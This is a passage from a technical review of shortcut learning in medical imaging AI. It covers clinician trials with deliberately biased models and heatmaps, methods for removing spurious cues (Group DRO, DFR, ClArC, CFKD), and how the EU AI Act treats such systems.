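Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that each of three conditions had contributed: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

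Participants saw the first two cases without AI scores, which gave a baseline. The next six cases included an AI score from 0 to 100 for each condition. In three of these, all the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three, a biased model supplied the score for one condition. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps whenever a score was above 50.

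The trial registration, reproduced by the trial-tracking site Syfrah, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them. One always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of at least 30. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Participants didn't know which kind of model they were seeing.

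According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased pneumonia model was really a network trained to predict age. For one patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such heatmaps and stop relying on the model.

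Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models harmed participants' diagnoses much more than the standard model helped them. Most of the harm came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have. The figures are averages over all three conditions, but the biased model affected the score for only one, so the harm to that diagnosis was probably greater than the average.

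With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the experiment only failed to detect a benefit. It can't rule out one large enough to undo more than half of the loss. There is good evidence that heatmaps didn't prevent the whole loss, because participants who saw them were still well below their baseline.

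A real shortcut might be harder to notice. The age network had learned nothing about pneumonia, so its map could fall entirely outside the lungs. A pneumonia model that used both age and the lungs would probably have a map that highlighted areas both inside and outside the lungs.

Many of the same researchers ran a follow-up with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). It confirmed the harm from wrong predictions but did not test explanations. For conditions the model usually got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's scores.

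When the team also hid those scores and told clinicians that the model was leaving the decision to them, accuracy was 55%. False alarms returned to about their normal level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this.

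The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would need something like the confidence scores that Chapagai and colleagues tested. Those scores only modestly separate correct flags from incorrect ones, so the system would probably hide many good predictions and show many bad ones.

### Other studies with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The largest had 118 participants, so the review does not include the 457-person experiment. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. More trust helps only if clinicians trust correct predictions more than wrong ones.

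Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even in deliberately misclassified cases. One of the positive studies showed clinicians similar cases and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis, rather than ordinary heatmaps. These two studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

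Some of the larger heatmap studies in the review found little benefit from the explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, which was not a significant further gain. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which heatmaps didn't reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand, which also makes a faulty explanation method an unlikely reason for the result. When 45 emergency physicians received COVID-19 predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work, they didn't change their diagnoses.

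*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review not limited to imaging, includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found that performance improved, six found no effect and two found that it got worse. The results conflict, and these counts don't show the average size of the effect because they give small and large studies equal weight.

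Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They report that 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but that half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a study by Senoner and colleagues that is the best evidence for heatmaps. Experts who saw saliency maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A safeguard should have this effect, but the finding conflicts with the results from the 92 radiologists.

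Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A map that points to one spot is easy to check if the expert can see at a glance whether anything is wrong there, but it's less helpful when the diagnosis depends on combining an X-ray with symptoms and blood tests. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar contrast from interviews with radiologists about a system that determines the stage of a cancer. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and find errors, but did not let them evaluate how the system determined the stage.

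### Why people spotted the snow but not the bias

Most of the 27 students in the husky–wolf experiment mentioned the snow, whereas the hospital clinicians did not reliably correct for a model that judged pneumonia by age. One difference is that the students had to judge the model itself and could see that a husky was not a wolf. The clinicians had to make a diagnosis without knowing the right answer or which predictions were wrong. Neither team compared the two tasks using the same explanations, so the effect of the task is untested.

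The students also saw ten predictions from one model, while each clinician saw three cases with a biased score and three without. Clinicians would find it hard to notice from three cases that a model gives everyone over 80 a high pneumonia score. Neither experiment varied the number of cases.

Time pressure is another possible reason. The 2025 survey allowed for about 20 minutes, or just over two minutes for each patient's history, test results and X-ray. A clinician in a hurry might hardly look at a heatmap, but the researchers didn't compare different time limits. An eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. This suggests a bad heatmap doesn't automatically draw attention, though it doesn't show that more time would help.

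No one had told the clinicians that some of the scores came from a biased model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments on how physicians learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions. It notes that people who hear nothing about a system's testing probably assume it works. The 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers did test a warning, which made people more critical of the bad model only if they also saw TCAV scores.

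Researchers have tested medical experience more directly than other differences between clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, than among inexperienced ones, from 79.7% to 19.8%. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. The team did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

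These comparisons measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how well they read a heatmap. The husky–wolf students may have been better at reading heatmaps because they had studied machine learning. In the 2025 study, clinicians who had used a decision support tool before lost 9 points, compared with 12 for those who had not. But the experienced users were also more often physicians, and using a tool is not the same as learning how models fail. None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to training in recognising shortcuts.

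The cue may also have been harder to interpret. Highlighted snow is easy to recognize as a problem, but highlighted bones might suggest the patient's age or position, or just a poor map. The planted-cue experiments varied how visible the cue was, and attribution maps showed a hospital tag far better than a slight blur. In the clinician experiment, the team designed all the biased maps to look obviously wrong, so the experiment can't show how much difference a subtler cue would have made.

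## Removing a shortcut once it is found

Clinicians can't reliably correct for a faulty model while treating patients, so it is better to repair the model before they use it. The available repair methods depend largely on whether the data contain counterexamples, which are cases where the cue and the label disagree.

The invented wolf collection has four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. The snow rule is wrong about everything in two of them, the 25 wolves without snow and the 25 huskies in snow, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though its overall accuracy is 95%. Researchers usually judge repairs by worst-group accuracy.

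### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to remove the cue from the training data and train again, but partial removal may leave traces that a network can still use. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tested this on handwritten digits after adding a watermark to every 6. Their method, DictXAI, writes each image x as a sum of patterns from a dictionary:

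x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

Each d is a small pattern such as a pen stroke, each α is the amount of that pattern in the image, and d₀ is whatever the patterns can't reproduce. The researchers subtracted the patterns whose attribution overlapped most with the watermark, which left the digit largely intact. For comparison, they blanked out pixels or square patches chosen by other attribution methods, which left grey areas with sharp edges.

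Networks retrained on the blanked-out images still relied on the watermark to some extent. Those retrained on the DictXAI images scored within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean digits, in a test where the watermark was equally common on every digit. However, the researchers gave every method the exact location of the watermark. Some cues have no exact location, such as the signs of the hospital that Zech and colleagues found across nearly the whole X-ray.

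A developer can instead add counterexamples, for instance by collecting more photos of huskies in snow. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates them by using an image generator to change each training photo just enough to change the model's answer. If the model relies on snow, adding snow to a photo of a husky may be enough to change the answer from "husky" to "wolf". A teacher, normally a human expert, then checks the altered photo. CFKD adds the photo to the training data with the label "husky" if the teacher still sees a husky, and discards it if the animal now looks like a wolf. Delzer and Bender note that CFKD can work even when the data contain no counterexamples, as in the original husky–wolf experiment.

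### Giving counterexamples more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so 50 counterexamples among 1,000 photos have little influence. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of loss_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. In the wolf collection, the animal rule is right 90% of the time in every group, so Group DRO would select it over the snow rule, even though the snow rule is more accurate overall. In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once and raises the weight of any group whose loss stays high.

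A large network can get around this by memorising the 50 counterexamples. Its training loss is then low in every group, although it still uses the snow to classify new photos. Developers try to prevent memorising by penalising large values of the network's adjustable numbers and by stopping training early.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a simpler method that retrains only the network's last layer, using a set with equal numbers from each group. For the wolf collection, this set could be 100 photos, with 25 each of wolves with snow, wolves without snow, huskies with snow and huskies without snow, so that snow no longer predicts the animal. The method assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the animal but gives the snow too much weight.

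### Acting on the cue inside the network

Two repair methods from the ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation) family first find the direction v that represents the cue in the network's activations, much as TCAV does for a concept. Researchers compare images of the same class with and without the cue, so that v doesn't also capture differences between classes.

Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, then gives every image the same value along that direction. If a is an image's list of internal numbers, z is the average list for images without the cue, and v has length 1, the corrected list is

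a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

Suppose the first number measures snow and the second measures how wolf-like the animal is. If photos without snow average 0.5 on the first number, projection changes a snowy photo's values from (3, 2) to (0.5, 2). The later layers then have no information about which photos had snow. If the two directions are not at right angles, the snow direction also carries information about the animal, and the projection removes some of that too.

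Right-reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, keeps the information but trains the network not to respond to it, by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ (∇h(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV calculates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An older method, *Right for the Right Reasons*, applies the same idea to pixels by penalising attribution to parts of the picture that a person has marked as irrelevant.

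Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested several such penalties in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared on its usual background. They estimated the background's direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both land and water. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% after ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties.

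A penalty on a fixed direction was less effective because the network learned to represent the background along a different direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, Group DRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods on five image collections:

- Squares: computer-drawn pictures in which the task is to tell dark squares from bright ones and the cue is the brightness of the background.
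- Smiling: celebrity faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling people.
- Blond: the same faces, with gender as the cue for hair colour.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose slides have different tints.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is the cue for the stage of growth.

For the first four, the researchers used 800 training and 200 validation images. In a "two-sided" version, 98% of the images in each class had the usual cue, which left two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In a "one-sided" version, the cue was evenly split in one class and split 98% to 2% in the other, which left one rare group. They used Follicles unaltered, and its smallest group made up about 8% of the images.

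The standard network trained on two-sided Squares scored 97.5% on the validation images and 51.1% on a test with equal groups. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the test images before and after each repair, with the best result in bold. Every repair except CFKD had exact labels showing which images contained the cue.

| Collection | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
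|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | **88.3** |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | **81.0** | 78.0 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | **51.2** |
| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | **84.4** |
| Blond, two-sided | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | **55.8** | 52.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | **67.9** |
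| Camelyon17, two-sided | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | **68.7** | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 42.1 | 60.5 | **75.6** | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles, unaltered | 48.1 | **70.8** | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better, and that CFKD was the most consistent. On their main measure, the average of the four groups' accuracies, CFKD was best in six of the nine tests.

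The worst-group results are more mixed. Averaged over the nine tests, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 22% to 63%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 61%. P-ClArC reached 48%, no better than Group DRO, which uses no explanations, and DFR reached 36%. On one-sided Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not explain the drop, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

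The comparison probably favours CFKD. Bender is one of the method's inventors, and the teacher was a second network instead of a human expert. This network was trained on data with equal groups, so it had seen far more counterexamples than the network being corrected. A human expert might also teach well for smiles, but would have to look at four altered versions of every training and validation image.

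The conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage, because it works best with images the network hasn't seen. Here it had to reuse training images, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was little left to learn from them. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it achieved the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods. With enough counterexamples, the repair that takes the least computation may therefore be good enough.

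### Labelling the counterexamples

Developers rarely have a list of which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their attribution maps.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on two-sided Squares, where the cue is simple and covers most of the picture. On two-sided Smiling, it assigned 30 images to a rare group that had only ten, and just six of the 30 belonged there. For Blond, it produced no usable labels. It sometimes found an unintended pattern instead, such as the colour behind the celebrities or a black bar across a few of the Camelyon17 images. These patterns may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

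Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same results. In the horse photos, SpRAy had a much easier cue to find, a tag that was either present or absent and appeared in about a fifth of the images.

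A repair can harm a model if it relies on wrong labels. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with exact labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy.

Much of the damage came from choosing between versions of a repaired model. Developers try many settings and keep the version that does best on the validation images, but with only two images from a rare group, the score for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A version that classifies 60% of that group correctly will get both images right 36% of the time, and one that classifies 90% correctly will miss at least one 19% of the time. The more settings developers try, the more likely they are to keep a version that scored well by luck. On two-sided Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels produced a version about as good as the best one with exact labels, but choosing by validation score selected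 a worse one.

### Attention heads and corner text

If a shortcut depended on a few components of a network, a developer might be able to remove it by switching them off. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tried this with the attention heads that focused on corner text in X-rays, but it affected the images with that text no more than others. They take this as evidence that other components can do the same job, but it could also be that the model wasn't using the text for its diagnosis.

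If the network picks up the text in many places, other components could still supply that information after three attention heads are removed. This is plausible because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread throughout the networks it studied. In those networks, early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and late layers mostly by losing the intended feature.

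Alternatively, the network may detect the text but hardly use it for diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first identified the main head in a network trained only on everyday photos. The head already focused on the corner, though it couldn't yet have learned that hospital text predicts disease. It may just respond to sharp contrast. Further training on X-rays left the behaviour almost unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the text being useful for diagnosis. But they used only 200 images, which may have been too few to change the head much.

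They also painted over the corner with realistic-looking tissue. In images where the head had focused on the text, its attention to the lungs rose by 52%, while in the other images it hardly changed. So the text does attract the head's attention. But the researchers measured only attention in this test, not diagnoses. Running the trained classifiers on the painted-over X-rays would help decide between the two readings. If the diagnoses changed, the classifier must have been using the text by some other route. Otherwise, the text probably made little difference.

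Even if a head passes on information about the text, later layers may not use it. Fel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a model encodes and what it relies on. For example, a system that screens job applications could encode an applicant's gender without using it in the score. Some of their penalties on Waterbirds brought worst-group accuracy to at least 93%, even though a simple detector could still read the background from the network's internal numbers almost perfectly.

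A detector can also miss information that is still in the network. Fel and colleagues applied an erasure method called LEACE at one layer of a network. At that layer, linear detectors, which draw a straight boundary, then did little or no better than guessing, but a more flexible detector still had an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, the linear detectors worked again.

### Letting a language model look for the cue

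All these repairs need someone to identify the cue, or at least recognise it in altered images. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues used a language model for this step. The task was to detect collapsed lungs, and the shortcut was again the chest drain. Each of the 1,152 training X-rays showed either both a collapsed lung and a drain or neither, so there were no counterexamples.

The classifier was a single layer on top of an existing chest X-ray network, which stayed fixed. To make that network's internal numbers readable, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 12,288. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. The team kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 rated each feature from 0 to 10 on how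 likely it was to be a spurious cue rather than evidence of disease.

It gave 38 features a score of at least 8. Some responded to drains, and others to heart-monitor leads, the edge of the image, or the "portable" text and side markers that Zech had also noticed in heatmaps. The team used these features to rank 600 other X-rays by how strongly they showed such cues, then compared the top and bottom of the ranking to find the directions to penalise.

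Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same classifier reached 56.0% when trained on data with equal groups. Several of the penalties based on the language model's choices did as well or better. A second version, in which the model looked specifically for tubes and drains, worked about equally well.

The process still relied partly on human knowledge. The instructions told the language model to look for medical equipment, among other things. The 600 X-rays and the validation images used to choose the settings each contained equal numbers of all four combinations of lung condition and the presence or absence of a drain. The language model never saw the drain labels, but someone had to know about the drain to assemble both sets.

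The test was also too small, with 25 patients per group, to safely conclude that the penalties beat balanced training. A score of 56% is about 14 patients out of 25, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 73%. Even the balanced classifier did only slightly better than chance in its worst group, so removing the drain shortcut did not produce a good detector of collapsed lungs.

### Lower accuracy and replacement cues

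Removing a shortcut often lowers accuracy on data where the shortcut still works. For example, a classifier that relies on the animal scores lower on the husky–wolf dataset than one that relies on snow.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off for skin cancer. Nearly half of the harmless training images showed a coloured calibration patch, and none of the cancerous ones did. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, while average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The average focus of the network's last-layer neurons on the patch barely changed, so DFR had mainly changed how the network combined its features. In a related test, retraining the last layer on balanced data gave these results:

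| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 92% | 81% |
| Harmless, with patch | 99% | 99% |
| Cancer, no patch | 57% | 75% |
| Cancer, with patch | 37% | 51% |

The repaired network found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Its average accuracy stayed at 84%, but a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary check.

Removing a shortcut can worsen a model's performance on some cases. When Le and colleagues removed the connections that seemed to encode the patch, detection of cancers without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, evidently because those connections also carried information about the cancer. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, Group DRO raised accuracy in the rare groups of two-sided Squares but lowered it in the common ones.

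Accepting such losses makes more sense when the cue is strongly correlated with one class. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that, on modified handwritten digits, repairs did not help substantially when 85% or less of the images with the cue belonged to its usual class. At 95%, most methods raised the AUC by about 0.05 to 0.1. Results on chest X-rays varied more.

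A network may also replace one cue with another. The change of direction on Waterbirds was a mild version of this, since the cue was still the background. Earlier audits suggest that different cues can replace the original. Jouaiti and Ma's classifier for slurred speech did just as well on silence after they equalised the volume. Cropping COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs didn't stop Ben Ahmed and colleagues' model from failing on images from other sources. Neither study identified what the model used instead.

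*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that even finding a group of images on which a model does badly may not show whether the cause is one cue, several cues or a lack of real evidence in the images. A developer who removes one cue therefore can't assume that it explained all the errors. Delzer and Bender corrected for only one cue in each collection, and they say that how well the repairs would work with several is still an open question.

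## What these failures imply for deployment

A developer who removes one shortcut can't be sure the model has no others, so hospitals and regulators have to decide how much evidence to require before doctors use the model. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence should include an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions.

### The case for requiring explanations

DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". They argue that a shortcut may work at a new hospital too, so a good score on external data can't establish that the model recognises the disease. Someone therefore has to examine what the model relies on.

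The chest drain and asthma cases suggest that the premise is sound. But the conclusion also depends on explanation methods being able to find the shortcuts that external tests miss, and the evidence for this is mixed. Nobody used a post hoc explanation to find the asthma rule or the drain. In the planted-cue experiments, attribution maps produced many false alarms and mostly did not reveal a blurred background. Even in the COVID-19 audit, the edited X-rays were stronger evidence than the maps.

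One team had already done roughly what DeGrave and colleagues recommend. *COVID-Net* describes how the team used an explanation method called GSInquire to audit its network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In several example images, GSInquire mainly highlighted areas of the lungs. The team concluded that the network "was not relying on improper information", such as markings on the film or objects outside the body.

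A few examples can't support such a general conclusion. A map that highlights the lungs also doesn't rule out a cue that covers the whole image, including the lungs, such as sharpness or contrast. Both cues separated the COVID-19 images from the rest in COVIDx, which the same developers had assembled. This doesn't prove that COVID-Net used either one, but it means a developer could meet a requirement to explain a model by providing maps that don't show whether the model relies on a shortcut.

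### The case against

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) oppose such a requirement in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that post hoc explanations give doctors false assurance about individual patients, and favour rigorous validation instead. Oakden-Rayner is the radiologist who noticed the missing drains.

Most of the later evidence suggests that explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch a model's errors on individual patients. Heatmaps were almost useless as a warning of false alarms at three hospitals. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still did worse with a biased model than without AI. The main counterexample is the study by Senoner and colleagues, in which saliency maps helped experts overrule wrong predictions.

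Their alternative works only if "rigorous" means more than a good average score on outside data. The pneumothorax model's average score hid its poor results on patients without chest drains.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a doctor judging one prediction, and DeGrave and colleagues with a developer auditing a model before anyone uses it. An explanation that guides the doctor poorly can still give the developer a useful lead, as the horse tag and the newsgroup headers did. They still disagree about whether a regulator should reject a well-validated model because it lacks an explanation. The planted-cue results count against such a rule. A requirement to test specific cues, by editing them or comparing patients with and without them, would produce more dependable evidence, although it wouldn't cover cues nobody had thought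 of.

### More hospitals and better data

Zech and colleagues call for testing at varied sites and in real use. Testing at more sites helps detect a shortcut that works at some hospitals and fails at others. If a shortcut works at 80% of hospitals, a model that relies on it has an 80% chance of passing a test at one randomly chosen hospital, but only a 33% chance of passing at all of five randomly chosen hospitals. If the shortcut works at every hospital, testing at more of them will not reveal it.

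Testing in real use could catch some of those failures. A pneumothorax model that runs on X-rays as they arrive will process many taken before anyone has inserted a drain, so the cases it misses should become apparent. The asthma rule is harder to catch because it stays accurate until doctors act on it.

DeGrave and colleagues also recommend changes that don't depend on explanation methods. They say researchers should publish details of the patients, hospitals and image processing behind each dataset, so that specialists can predict likely shortcuts and developers can adjust for them. They also say developers should collect and process training images the way the model's future users will.

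They also suggest a better prediction task, such as grading how much evidence of COVID-19 is visible in the X-ray. An infected person's lungs can look normal, and a network trained to predict infection can lower its loss on such an image only by using something other than visible disease. Training it to grade visible evidence instead would make such shortcuts much less useful.

Better training methods can't always make up for bad data. Some methods teach a network to ignore which source an image came from, in the hope that it will work on images from other sources. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this is impossible when one source supplied all the COVID-19 images and another all the rest, because the source and the diagnosis coincide and a network that ignored one would have to ignore the other.

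### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues for using models that people can read from the start, rather than explaining an opaque model or trusting its test scores. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. For example, LIME's simple formula might give a patch half the weight it really has. A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation.

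The asthma case is the best evidence for this view, and Caruana's later readable models were often as accurate as opaque ones. But recognizing that the rule was wrong also required knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A reader without medical training might have accepted it.

Image classifiers are harder to interpret because people can understand a model's weights only if they understand its inputs. People can usually read a logistic regression, but the husky–wolf classifier's inputs came from inside another network, so nobody could have discovered its reliance on snow by looking at its weights. Some image classifiers are designed to be interpretable, and Sun reported encouraging results with one that reliably identified reliance on planted cues. However, planted cues are easier to interpret than faint signs of a hospital spread across a whole X-ray.

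### Which checks suit which shortcuts

The table compares six checks across six of the cases. A site-only baseline is a model that predicts using only where an image came from. "Found" and "confirmed" describe results that researchers reported. "Found" means the check first revealed the problem or pointed to the cue, and "confirmed" means it tested something they already knew or suspected. "Could" and "unlikely" are inferences about checks that researchers did not report using in that case or that were inconclusive.

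| Shortcut | External test | Site-only baseline | Subgroup comparison | Adding or removing the cue | Attribution map | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Could | Unlikely | Confirmed | Could | Confirmed | Could |
| Hospital | Found | Confirmed | Found | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Horse tag | Could | Could | Confirmed | Confirmed | Found | Could |
| COVID-19 sources | Confirmed | Could | Could | Confirmed | Found | Could |
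| Asthma | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Could | Could | Found |
| Chest drain | Unlikely | Unlikely | Confirmed | Could | Could | Could |

For the hospital model, the subgroup comparison compares the pooled score with the scores within each hospital. The well-known token maps aren't a success for attribution maps, because they explained a network other than the pneumonia model. Editing the X-rays would probably also have failed, since signs of the hospital appeared almost everywhere in them.

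A subgroup comparison was possible for the COVID-19 models because about a quarter of the GitHub-COVID images did not show the disease. A model that had learned only to recognise the source would have done badly at separating images with the disease from those without it within that collection.

Subgroup comparison would probably miss only the asthma rule, and editing the cue would probably miss only the hospital cue, so together they could cover all six cases. Both usually require someone to think of the cue first. Oakden-Rayner thought of the drain after reading through the model's mistakes. The table has no column for this check, which needs little more than time and expertise.

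The site-only baseline covers fewer cases but takes almost no work. A developer needs only the labels and a record of where each image came from, and can run the baseline before training a network.

All six cases are ones that somebody noticed, so the table probably makes the checks look better than they are.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the strictest requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI in medical devices if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product, so the requirements will cover many X-ray classifiers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August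 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

Models already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a pneumonia model in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to have suitable practices for dealing with the origin of their data, the assumptions behind them, and any biases likely to affect health and safety. The training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and take account of the setting where people will use the system. A developer who did this properly should notice that all the COVID-19 images came from one source. Representative data wouldn't remove every shortcut, though. If 80% of collapsed lungs in a hospital's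 records have a drain, a faithful sample will have the same share.

*Article 13*, on transparency, requires that users be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A developer who knows that a model misses collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains should therefore say so in the instructions. A developer who never checked has less to disclose, although a shortcut that researchers have already reported is arguably foreseeable. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system with no such ability can still comply.

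Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Developers must declare the accuracy they measured, but the article doesn't specify an external test or separate results for each hospital. Alone, the article might allow the developer of the 2018 pneumonia model to declare the pooled AUC of 0.931. The data requirements make this harder to defend, because a test set in which a patient's hospital strongly predicts the diagnosis does not represent conditions at a single hospital where doctors would use the model.

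None of these three articles requires a particular explanation method or a test for shortcuts. Article 14, on human oversight, is probably the closest the Act comes to mentioning heatmaps. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The clinician experiments suggest that adding a heatmap would not be enough for either.

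*Article 86* of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. A patient whose X-ray goes through a classifier that is high-risk only as a medical device has no such right. Where the right applies, it covers the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is much less than an account of the features the model used.

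The requirements for medical AI may still change. The European Union regulation requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit any of the articles above except the right to an explanation. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the medical device rules and the list of product laws that the Act refers to.

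### What the US regulator recommends

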